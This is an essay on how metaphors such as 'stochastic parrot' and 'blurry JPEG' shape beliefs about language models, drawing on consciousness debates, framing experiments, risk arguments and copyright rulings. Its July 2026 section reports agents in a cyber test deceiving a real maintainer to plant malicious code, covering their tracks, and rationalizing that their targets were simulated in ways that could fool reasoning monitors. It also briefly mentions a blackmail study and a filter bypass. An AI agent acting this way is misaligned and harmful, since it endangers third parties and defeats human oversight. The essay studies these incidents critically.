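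Rob Wiblin replies in 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* that an actor playing Caesar doesn't feel what Caesar felt but still feels something. This identifies the gap in Chiang's argument, because Caesar is fictional but whatever writes his lines is not, and a novelist with a mind can invent a character without one. Chiang's example shows only that we can't learn what a model is like from what its character says about itself. Wiblin also rejects the comparison with space travel, since we know enough physics to rule out the astronaut but don't know how experience arises in anything. He still agrees that a chatbot's words are hardly any evidence of consciousness.

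Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) reproduces Chiang's claim that being open to a conscious language model is like being open to a conscious Microsoft Word. Chiang means that a saved conversation is only a document. But Wiblin points out that a model calculates, while a document does nothing by itself. The same post includes a better challenge from Adrian de Wynter, who built a simple neural network inside the strategy game *Age of Empires II*. In principle, a large enough version could do the same calculations as a chatbot. Anyone who credits the chatbot with understanding because of its answers then has to say whether the game understands too. De Wynter takes no side and asks researchers to state what they are measuring before they attribute human traits to anything.

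Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort objections to digital consciousness by their force. The weakest are objections only to the theory that the right computation is enough for consciousness, the middle kind are reasons to think that conscious digital systems are unlikely in practice, and the strongest are reasons to think that they are impossible. Chiang's argument is of the middle kind, because he is certain that current models are not conscious but allows that there may be some way to make a conscious program. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog warns in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* that people might pass bad laws to protect programs that feel nothing, or mistreat enormous numbers of programs that do feel.

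Chiang separately argues that moral reasoning needs emotions and a history of hurting others and being hurt, so a model can only rephrase people's moral reasoning. In one experiment, Claude wrote that it could not "in good conscience" express a view it believed to be false. On Chiang's account, those words meant no more than the recorded message "Your call is important to us". Wiblin notes that many philosophers deny that moral reasoning depends on emotion. But Chiang's practical worry doesn't depend on who is right. People who let a chatbot make a hard decision may no longer feel responsible for it, and a company encourages this by advertising the product's good character.

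Unlike much of the criticism that uses the other images, Chiang's essay doesn't conclude that models are useless. He writes that a lack of experience has little bearing on whether they are useful tools, which seems right, since an unconscious machine can beat a grandmaster at chess. He also thinks they might change some kinds of work.

### Role-play and social technology

Chiang borrows the idea of a character from Shanahan, who uses it more neutrally. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed describing a chatbot as role-playing. In their example, a person playing twenty questions thinks of an object at the start and keeps it throughout the game. A chatbot generates a claim to have thought of one, but if you ask for the answer at the end and then regenerate the reply, the new reply may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.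 The chatbot never had a fixed object, because at each point it could continue as any of several players, and sampling picked one.

This image keeps the mechanism of next-token prediction and explains why the base model loved science as Sarah and scorned it as Bob, and why chatbots talk about their childhood. It also doesn't suggest that the behavior is harmless, since an agent with email access can send real emails while playing a character who fears being shut down.

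The role-play metaphor explains less about ability. An actor can play a brilliant mathematician without knowing any mathematics, but a model in that role has to produce steps that a proof checker will accept. The metaphor also suits base models better than current assistants. Post-training makes one character much more stable, and Chiang reports that Anthropic trains Claude to give answers consistent with its constitution. Once a role is that hard to drop, it's unclear how playing it differs from having that character.

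In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare language models to markets, bureaucracies and libraries, which reorganize relations between people. They argue that it is a mistake to see the models as agents in the making. When someone asks a chatbot how to comfort a grieving friend, the answer draws on thousands of people who wrote about grief. The user has a relationship with those writers but seems to be dealing only with a machine. With access to the model and its training text, researchers can sometimes trace an answer back to particular sources.

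Comparing a language model to a market or a bureaucracy doesn't belittle it, since both have changed the world more than most inventions. The comparison explains why a chatbot can provide so much information, and draws attention to the people whose writing the company used to build it and the people who control it. It also avoids the question of whether the machine has a mind, because that question doesn't arise for a market.

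But the comparison doesn't help much in predicting what a model will do. It gives no reason to expect that a model will make errors on unlikely ciphers or plan a rhyme a line ahead. It also fits reinforcement learning less well, because a model that practices on programs and proofs learns partly from whether its own attempts work, and no earlier author wrote those attempts. Farrell and Shalizi wrote in May 2026 that people can rig language models to produce text that "loosely approximate[s]" human reasoning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared six months later relied on the work of generations of mathematicians, as a social technology would, but none of them had written the proof.

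## Whether a description changes what people believe about AI

Critics who call a chatbot a parrot hope the word will stop people from overestimating it, while those who object to the word worry that it leads people to underestimate the technology. Both sides assume that a description can change what people believe, and some evidence supports this. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that described crime either as a virus infecting a city or as a beast preying on it. People who thought of crime as a virus were more likely to prefer rehabilitation to punishment. A description of a chatbot may have less influence, because people also judge chatbots by what they have seen them do.

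### The metaphors people choose themselves

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 new people in each of twelve months, and the sample closely matched the US population in age, gender, education and ethnicity. After exclusions, including answers that ChatGPT had probably written, they had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors, which fall into a few rough kinds:

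| Kind | Metaphors and their share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Machines | tool (10%), robot (8%), computer (7%) |
| Sources of information | search engine (9%), library (5%) |
| People | assistant (8%), child (4%), teacher (3%), friend (2%), thief (0.5%) |
| Minds and supernatural beings | brain (10%), genie (4%), god (1%), folklore character (1%) |
| Nature | life form (2%), animal (2%), unexplored realm (2%) |
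| Other | force that shapes the future (5%), mirror (4%), synthesizer that combines things (3%) |

None of the critics' five images is on the list. The mirror is closest to the parrot, since people who chose it wrote about AI imitating or echoing humans. But a few individual answers resemble the critics' images. One person described a computer "predicting the next word" without understanding, and another compared AI to a copy machine that tries to replicate the information it takes in.

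The answers also give some idea of how people think a chatbot produces its text. About one in seven people compared AI to a search engine or a library. One of them wrote that it was as if Google pretended to be a human and gave the top answers instead of linking to pages. This is wrong for a language model without tools, which looks nothing up. Someone who believes it will expect every answer to have a source and have no reason to suspect that a reference is invented. But a metaphor is weak evidence of how people think AI works. The researchers had told participants that accuracy didn't matter, and "library" may describe what someone uses AI for. To find out, a survey would have to ask people directly where the words in a chatbot's answer come from.

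Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 percent. People used "teacher", "friend" and "assistant" more often, and "computer" and "search engine" less often. Their metaphors also suggested more warmth but slightly less competence. So in the first years of ChatGPT's popularity, the public's own metaphors were moving away from those of the critics.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much people trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much a person used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the choice of metaphor raised this to 15 percent, and adding scores for how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound raised it to 21 percent. The same steps raised the figure for willingness to adopt AI from 10 to 18 percent. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief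 trusted it much less.

Software calculated the scores, and they are crude. "Shoddy thief" counted as warm, for example, and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. People who use human-like metaphors also don't always trust AI more. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less.

These correlations don't show that metaphors cause trust. Someone who already trusts AI may call it a teacher for that reason, and because each person took part only once, the data can't show which came first. A third factor may also shape both, as when an illustrator who is losing work to AI calls it a thief and distrusts it. The analysis accounted for how often people used AI, but not for whether it had served them well. Everyone gave a metaphor before answering the trust questions, so thinking of one may have influenced their answers. To find out whether descriptions change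 beliefs, researchers have to randomly assign people to descriptions.

### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, did this with videos. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults who knew little about AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes. All three had the same narrator and a similar account of how models learn from huge amounts of text, but each had one section of its own. (The three versions follow Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.)

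In the machine video, the narrator explained next-word prediction with the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and said that models work from the statistics of language. This video therefore covers much of what "autocomplete" and "mere statistics" describe. In the tool video, the narrator listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing requests. In the companion video, the narrator said that talking to a model was like talking to a close friend who truly cares, and called models "social and intelligent beings".

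Everyone then rated how capable language models were of 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). These ranged from remembering things and having intentions to feeling tired. A statistical analysis sorted them into three groups:

| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
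| Emotional, such as having intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The overall difference of 0.36 points is modest. Judging by the confidence intervals, it is a little over 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video. Viewers had therefore inferred other capacities for themselves, which is the last step in the argument from comparison.

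The machine video didn't lower the ratings. People who had just learned that a model predicts the next word rated its mental capacities about the same as people who had watched nothing did. The emotional ratings were already so close to 1 that they had little room to fall, but the cognitive ones could have dropped a lot. Perhaps most participants already thought of a chatbot as a machine. The narrator also never said what such a machine can't do, and viewers evidently didn't infer it.

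The video did affect other attitudes, and it didn't make people dismissive. Compared with people who saw no video, its viewers felt more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7) and more confident that they could get one to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), whose viewers attributed the most mental capacity to the models.

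In August 2025 the researchers recruited 604 new participants, showing some the same videos and others no video. The companion video again raised the ratings, which now covered a shorter list of ten capacities. Participants also answered eight difficult two-choice questions, reading a response to each from a fictitious chatbot called Theta before answering. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted the answer. When asked whether people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica, Theta answered yes in one response but then mentioned that the government had completely banned diving there.

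Chen and colleagues had expected the videos to affect how often people relied on Theta, but all four groups agreed with it 74 to 77 percent of the time. The machine video made a difference only when an explanation contradicted itself. Participants as a whole agreed with 85 percent of the consistent responses and 62 percent of the inconsistent ones, compared with 87 and 57 percent among those who saw the machine video. A contradiction cut the odds of agreement to about a third for people who saw no video and to about a fifth for those who saw the machine video. The machine video seems to have made people more discriminating but not more distrustful overall.

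It is less clear that this helped them. Theta's inconsistent responses were right as often as its consistent ones, and participants chose the correct answer about 45 percent of the time with either kind. They agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, perhaps because many of the true answers are surprising. Outside an experiment, someone who notices a contradiction can look it up, so wariness should be more useful there. The effect also comes from a single experiment, while the companion effect has appeared twice.

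Using a chatbot weakened the effect of a description. Among viewers of the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.41 for those who answered the questions with Theta before rating the capacities and 5.83 for those who did the ratings first. The tool video's viewers showed a similar drop. Half of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, so it may have disappointed people more than a real chatbot would.

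### The same articles in different words

The companion video used warm words, but the narrator also made factual claims, such as that a model can show empathy, so either the wording or the claims could have changed the ratings. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the wording separately in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They studied **anthropomorphic language**, which attributes human traits or mental states to a machine.

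The researchers gave 718 Americans with no background in computer science three neutral articles, either about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each set had two versions with the same content. Participants read in the anthropomorphic version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the plain version that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". To write the plain version, the researchers replaced verbs such as "thinks" and rephrased sentences to describe people using the model instead of the model acting by itself.

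Another 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including a news story about warnings from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and an Anthropic study in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The questions measured 13 outcomes, including beliefs about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

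Hou and colleagues judged the results by **Bayes factors**, which measure how many times more probable the results are if there is an effect than if there is none. They took a factor above 3 as evidence of an effect, one below 1/3 as evidence of no effect, and anything in between as inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish "no effect" from "too little data to tell".

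When they combined the two technologies, they found evidence that the wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The other one, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. The evidence is thinner for the articles about language models alone. There, seven outcomes favored no effect and six were inconclusive:

- loss of control
- the user's responsibility for harm
- the AI system's own responsibility for harm
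- whether AI will be as good as doctors
- whether AI will be as good as teachers
- whether AI can replace human interaction

So writing about chatbots as if they think may still make readers somewhat more afraid of losing control of them, but a large immediate effect is unlikely. The anthropomorphic articles about language models also did not lead readers to use more anthropomorphic language when they described a conversation with a chatbot.

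The danger articles changed two of the outcomes. Opinions of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 147,324. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The evidence favored no change in three others: the responsibility of users, the responsibility of developers, and a combined measure of whether AI will replace human work. Results for the other eight were inconclusive. Loss of control was one of these, even though the articles discussed how an AI might seek power.

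The researchers' method may have hidden a change. They compared the danger group only with itself, before and after reading. The second set of questions about control described more extreme possibilities, such as people being unable to turn an advanced AI off, and agreement fell in every group. All groups started at about 3.2. Those who read the danger articles finished at 3.07, those who read about language models at 2.8 to 2.9, and those who read about recommendation systems at 2.4 to 2.5. The danger articles may therefore have kept readers worried who would otherwise have agreed less.

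The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, so the fall in that score is weak evidence on its own. But the other groups' confidence in safety testing rose slightly, as did their opinion of AI's effect on society, which makes it more likely that the danger articles caused both falls.

An older study of product descriptions also found that wording had little effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, such as two legal advice services. For each pair, they randomly assigned an anthropomorphic description to one product and a plain description to the other. When people chose the product they would trust for their own use, they picked the one with the anthropomorphic description 51 percent of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. The researchers,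 who include Emily Bender, warn that anthropomorphic language risks misplaced trust, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The exceptions were recommendation systems and personal assistants, for which people tended to prefer the anthropomorphic descriptions, and drones, for which they preferred the plain descriptions in the first of two rounds. With this many products, some differences will arise by chance. The comments suggest that people cared more about what a product would do than how it was described. One participant was more willing to trust AI to transport goods than to transport people.

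### Wording, content and source

The results are consistent if we separate a description's wording from its content. Hou and colleagues' edited articles contained the same claims in different words, and readers' opinions hardly differed. Inie and colleagues also changed mainly the wording and found no overall effect. The companion video and the danger articles contained claims about what AI can do or might cause, and these claims changed people's beliefs. The machine video also had its own content, but it covered how a model works and hardly mentioned what a model can't do, and ratings of mental capacities did not change.

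Wording could still do harm. Participants read for less than an hour, and nearly nine in ten of those in Hou and colleagues' study had already used a chatbot. Years of headlines about machines that think could have an effect that a single reading doesn't. Even a very small shift in belief could matter if it affected millions of voters.

None of these experiments tested whether the source of a description matters. Chen and colleagues used the same narrator in all their videos, and they point out that a message's effect may depend on whether it comes from a university or an industry executive. This matters for the deflationary metaphors because they are usually attributed to a named person. Readers may accept the blurry JPEG metaphor because they admire Ted Chiang's stories, or reject a defense of chatbots because its author works for a company that sells them.

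It is also unclear whether a deflationary metaphor affects beliefs more as a change in wording does or more as a change in content does. Readers may treat "stochastic parrot" as a rude name for something they already have a view about, in which case it should have as little effect as Hou and colleagues' edits. But if they infer from it that a model can only repeat what it has seen, it should have an effect like the companion video's, in the opposite direction.

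### An experiment on the images themselves

No known experiment has shown people the parrot, autocomplete, JPEG or bullshit metaphor and measured what they then believed. The machine video comes closest, but its narrator explained next-word prediction without comparing a model to anything belittling. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) mentions a parrot-shaped AI device that sits on the user's shoulder to make clear that its words are imitation, but only as an example of design. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested how people react to the randomness that the word "stochastic" refers to, without using any metaphor. They showed people either one answer or ten answers from a model, then asked about trust and human-likeness.

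A direct test could randomly give people one of five short texts:

1. An article about something unrelated.
2. A plain explanation of next-token prediction.
3. The same explanation with the parrot comparison added.
4. The parrot comparison alone.
5. The plain explanation with an explicit statement that such a system can't solve new problems.

Comparing the second and third groups would show what the image adds to the facts. If the third group's beliefs matched the fifth group's, that would probably mean readers draw the conclusion themselves. The same design would work for the other images.

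The questions should be about a particular model's performance, because a general rating of trust can't show whether people have become better informed. Participants could predict whether the model will solve a puzzle written that week, invent a reference or recite the first page of a famous novel. The researchers would then test the model to check those predictions. The parrot metaphor might make people too pessimistic about the puzzle, while the blurry JPEG metaphor might make them wrongly confident that the model can't recite the page.

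Such a study would have to be large. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would need about 21/*d*² people in each group. Detecting an effect as large as the companion video's, about 0.4, would take around 130 people per group. A two-word image may well have a smaller effect. If the effect were 0.2, the study would need 525 people per group, or about 2,600 across all five groups.

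In a second round, the researchers could attribute the same text to a linguist, an AI company or nobody, to test the effect of the source. They should also question everyone again a month later. By then most participants would have used a real chatbot, and a few minutes with Theta were enough to weaken the companion video's effect.

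## How the images are used in arguments about danger, regulation and copyright

Writers and lawyers use these metaphors in disputes over which AI dangers governments should prepare for and whether a company that trained a model on someone's book has copied the book.

### One description, two conclusions about risk

People draw opposite conclusions about danger from the idea that a chatbot only predicts text and understands nothing. Some conclude that it can't be very dangerous, so warnings that AI could escape human control are hype. Others conclude that its lack of understanding makes it dangerous, because people will trust it anyway. Neither conclusion follows from the description alone. The first also depends on the assumption that only something with a mind could work against people, and the second on the assumption that people will rely on a program because it sounds competent.

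Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna draw both conclusions in *The AI Con* (2025). They begin with a forum that Senator Chuck Schumer held in Washington in late 2023. Schumer asked the guests for their p(doom), the probability that machines with minds of their own will kill everyone, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers fantasy. They think talk of doom lets powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring the harm that automated systems already do. According to a 2025 review in net.wars, they see people who predict catastrophe and people who promise utopia as two sides of the same coin. They dismiss examples like HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, as "fake scenarios".

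Bender and Hanna want lawmakers to look at more ordinary harms. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had matched his driver's license photo to a picture of a thief. Three years later they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar false match. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their book, adds the case of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook in 2017. Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and the Israeli authorities arrested him without asking anyone who spoke Arabic. In 2023 a court fined the lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had relied on legal precedents from ChatGPT that the opposing lawyers couldn't find. Bender and Hanna write that in all these cases someone oversold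 a system, people used it as advertised, and somebody got hurt.

These examples show that a program can do serious damage without understanding anything. Bender and Hanna must therefore be arguing only that a machine that works against people on its own belongs in science fiction, not that anything without understanding is harmless.

### Harper's essay and Piper's charge

Tyler Austin Harper's essay *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, published in *The Atlantic* on 6 June 2025, calls language models "impressive probability gadgets" that write by guessing which word is likely to come next. Harper argues that people who don't know this are "AI illiterate" and therefore vulnerable, for instance to companies that offer chatbots in place of lost friends. Sweaty Spice's *The Dangers of GenAI and AI illiteracy* reproduces the passage.

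Harper also uses the description to attack the industry. The essay takes the suggestion that the industry is based on a scam from *The AI Con* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. But Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent* quotes the caveat that calling AI a con doesn't mean it "will not transform the world".

Kelsey Piper attacked this essay in The Argument, calling its account of language models "highbrow misinformation", a term the philosopher Joseph Heath coined for certain claims about climate change. Such claims circulate among well-informed readers of respected publications. They are rarely false word for word, but they leave most readers with a false belief. Piper thinks "it only predicts the next word" works the same way. It sounds technical, writers can quote respected people in support, and it gives readers an excuse to ignore both the industry's promises and the warnings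 that AI might act against human interests. Piper says Harper kept promoting the essay as an answer to people who expect AI to change employment soon, which fits badly with Harper's own caveat.

The charge fits some of Harper's sentences better than others. A model's output does consist of guesses about the next word. In the video experiment, people who had just heard this explained didn't rate models' mental abilities any lower. But Harper also writes that models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, and presents the guessing as if it proved this. A reader who believes that models can't understand anything will probably expect failures that stopped happening some time ago.

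As a replacement, Piper writes that people will best predict Claude's behavior on almost any computer task by expecting it to do what a very smart, very motivated human would do. A reader called this hyperbole and asked whether Piper would give Claude a credit card and let it book flights and hotels. The objection is useful because it concerns what the program can access as well as how clever it is.

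### The effect on demand for regulation

Kempt and Lavie worry about the political effects of the parrot metaphor. They argue that someone who knows little about language models and pictures a parrot may underestimate the models and so be less prepared for the risks of using them. A public that thinks of the models as parrots might also see less need to regulate or limit them.

They give no evidence for this effect, and there are reasons to doubt that it is large. Bender, who helped invent the parrot image, wants tighter rules. Americans also already distrust AI a good deal. Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* quotes Harper's figures from an April 2025 Pew Research Center study, in which 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of American adults thought AI would make the United States better. Harper calls this suspicion something to build on.

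The image could have more influence on which rules people ask for. The obvious remedy for misplaced trust is to limit where police, courts and welfare offices may act on an automated decision. A government worried about agents doing things nobody asked for will want tests before release and controls on what agents can connect to. A voter who thinks of every language model as a parrot can support the limits but see no reason for the tests.

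### Who gains from an impressive description

Critics accused of belittling the technology with their images reply that inflated descriptions help the companies selling it. Bender and Hanna argue that stories about world-ending machines make the people who build them look powerful, "if not godlike". Bender says the label "AI" itself began as marketing. The researchers who planned a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956 needed a name for a mixed collection of problems, one that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. The incentive has grown since then. Bender and Hanna report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of everything they invested.

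They suggest saying "automation" instead, and asking what exactly a system automates. This is good advice because it distinguishes a program that matches faces from one that writes letters. They also suggest mentally replacing "AI" with "mathy maths", which is less informative. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi similarly view them as a social technology.

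The point about motives is fair, but a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. Companies also sometimes benefit from modest descriptions of their products. A developer facing a lawsuit over an agent's actions, for example, would prefer to call the agent a tool. Evidence about what agents do is therefore more useful when it comes from people with no product to sell.

### What an agent did in July 2026

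The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what the leading models can do. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. Agents worked on their own to find a protected piece of data. The institute had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of this test. In 10 of them, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organizations. One of the 10 was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats the figure for Mythos 5.

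In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In another case, an agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

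A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. But AISI adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier.

The institute acknowledges that the test conditions made this behavior more likely. These models aren't available to the public in this configuration. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible by permitted means, but the agent also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

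It was also unclear whether the agent believed its targets were real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

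The maintainer received malicious code and messages from people who didn't exist. A deflationist can say, as about GPT-4 and the insider tip, that the model was only continuing a familiar story about a determined hacker, and may be right. But even if the model understood nothing, it doesn't follow that it posed no danger.

The incident also counts against the narrower claim that a machine working against people on its own is fiction. No one told the agent to deceive anybody, and the institute writes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. But ten runs of a permissive test are very weak evidence about whether AI could destroy humanity, and Bender and Hanna could fairly point out that people had opened the connection and removed the filters.

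Piper's rule of thumb is no better a guide here than the parrot metaphor. A smart, motivated employee in a training exercise would be unlikely to try to sabotage a stranger's software. The institute seems to have expected the agents to behave much like that employee. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. Bender and Hanna warn about this kind of misplaced trust, although they mostly have in mind systems that fail because they aren't capable enough.

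### Why the connections matter

How much harm a piece of text can do depends on what happens to it after the model writes it. The malicious code from the July test would have had very different effects in other settings:

| What the model is connected to | What its malicious code can do |
|---|---|
| A chat window | Nothing, unless a reader copies the code and runs it |
| A sealed network of simulated machines | Damage the simulation |
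| The open internet | Reach a real project, where a maintainer has to spot it |
| An account that can approve changes | Go straight into software that other people install |

The model could be the same in all four rows, with the same parameters and whatever inner life it has or lacks. Similarly, computer viruses have done billions of dollars of damage because they could run on other people's machines, even though they understand nothing.

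People can also connect a system's output to an action, as when police in Detroit made arrests based on the output of face-matching software. The arrests and the July test are therefore more alike than the dispute over how to interpret them suggests. In both, a system produced a bad output, something turned that output into an action, and the outcome depended on whether a person checked it first. The maintainer looked closely at the code, but the Detroit detectives didn't acknowledge their mistake until Robert Williams, already under arrest, held the printed picture next to his face.

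The number of runs also matters. Suppose an agent oversteps once in 10,000 runs (an invented rate, far below the one in July's unusual conditions). Someone who uses it a few times a day may never see this happen, but across a million runs a day it would happen about 100 times. AISI (2026) notes that people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised, so a person would be watching fewer of those 100 runs.

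What happens inside a model still matters for predicting and preventing such behavior, even though the damage doesn't depend on it. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning might let an attack through because the agent wrote that the target is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. The institute's own response deals mostly with the agent's connections to other systems. It is restricting internet access in its tests and adding monitoring that can block an action while the agent is still running.

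### Compression as an accusation of copying

The blurry JPEG is the central metaphor in copyright cases. Chiang used it to argue that a chatbot's answers, like a blurry picture, are worse than the originals, but lawyers for authors use it to argue that copying has taken place, since a JPEG of a photograph is still a copy of it.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and a court is more likely to allow it if the use is transformative, meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag quotes the transcript of a hearing on 22 May 2025, at which the authors' side argued that training is not transformative because it compresses the books' expressive content into a model, and that the model is "just repeating over and over the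 training data".

The speaker gave a ZIP file as an example of lossy compression, but ZIP compression is lossless. The argument also has a gap, because whether a model contains a copy is a separate question from whether the use is transformative. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled that Google's scanning of millions of complete books for a search service was fair use, even though the scans were copies.

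Judge William Alsup kept the questions apart in the same way. In the *Bartz* ruling of June 2025, Alsup took for granted that the trained models had retained compressed copies of the books, and nevertheless held that training them was fair use. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave its users infringing text. (The ruling did not excuse the library of pirated books that Anthropic had also built.)

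The journalist Alex Reisner thinks the court was too lenient with Anthropic. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), he argues that language models store books and look things up in them, rather than learning from them at all. Some of the article is hard to dispute. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. Researchers have since recovered nearly complete novels from several companies' models, so these statements were false as general claims.

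But Reisner then describes a language model as essentially a huge database of contexts and the tokens most likely to follow each one. That describes the phone's word table, and a table with a row for every context would be impossibly large. Reisner also quotes Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, who said in 2022 that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could re-create any of them. The file has room for about 20 bytes per megabyte of pictures, roughly enough for a three-word caption. A researcher did show Reisner how to get near-exact copies of several dozen training images out of Stability's model, Stable Diffusion, but that falls far short of being able to re-create any image in the training set.

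A model can both store text and learn from it. A student who knows one sonnet by heart may also have learned how to write sonnets, and reciting that sonnet is no evidence to the contrary. Reisner needs storing and learning to be alternatives, because the article also uses the storage image to argue against predictions that AI will make scientific discoveries or improve itself in an "intelligence explosion". A model that had only stored its training text could not have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though that doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is coming.

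Matthew Sag, a law professor, responds to both Reisner and the plaintiffs in *Bartz*. Sag considers the word "compression" technically accurate as computer scientists use it, but "thoroughly misleading" to everyone else. People treat an MP3 as equivalent to the recording, but a language model's losses are much less even, as the tests on books showed, and nobody can predict exactly which works it will keep. Finding one memorized book therefore doesn't prove that the model has memorized the rest. Sag thinks the word lets people avoid the hard factual question of how much of each work a model has kept.

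By the same reasoning, "learning", the industry's favorite word, is just as uninformative for a court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended a "right to learn" from books "like a human can", and Sag lists "learning" and "compression" as equally valid labels for the process.

Sag adds that memorized text matters for fair use only if it reaches users of the finished product. On this view, a company could keep a memorized novel in its model as long as it reliably stopped the model from reciting it. Reisner doubts that companies can reliably prevent this. For example, when OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 blocked requests to imitate the game *Animal Crossing*, people got around the block by asking for "crossing aminal".

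### What the courts in Munich and London held

In November 2025, two European courts had to say whether a model contains copies, and they gave opposite answers within a week.

The Munich case concerned nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA, a society that licenses music, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favor. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court counted both memorizing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user as acts of reproduction. European law allows copying for text and data mining (automated analysis), but the court applied this exception only to the preparation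 of training data, because lyrics that remain in a finished model no longer serve any analysis.

According to The Atlantic, the judge compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files. The court also had better evidence than this comparison. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage saying that the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of memorized text were "often close to 100%". At a probability of 99 percent, a token takes about 0.0145 bits to specify, so a lyric of 200 tokens takes about 3 bits, compared with more than 3,000 without a model. Nearly all the information needed to write out the lyric is therefore already in the model rather than supplied by the user.

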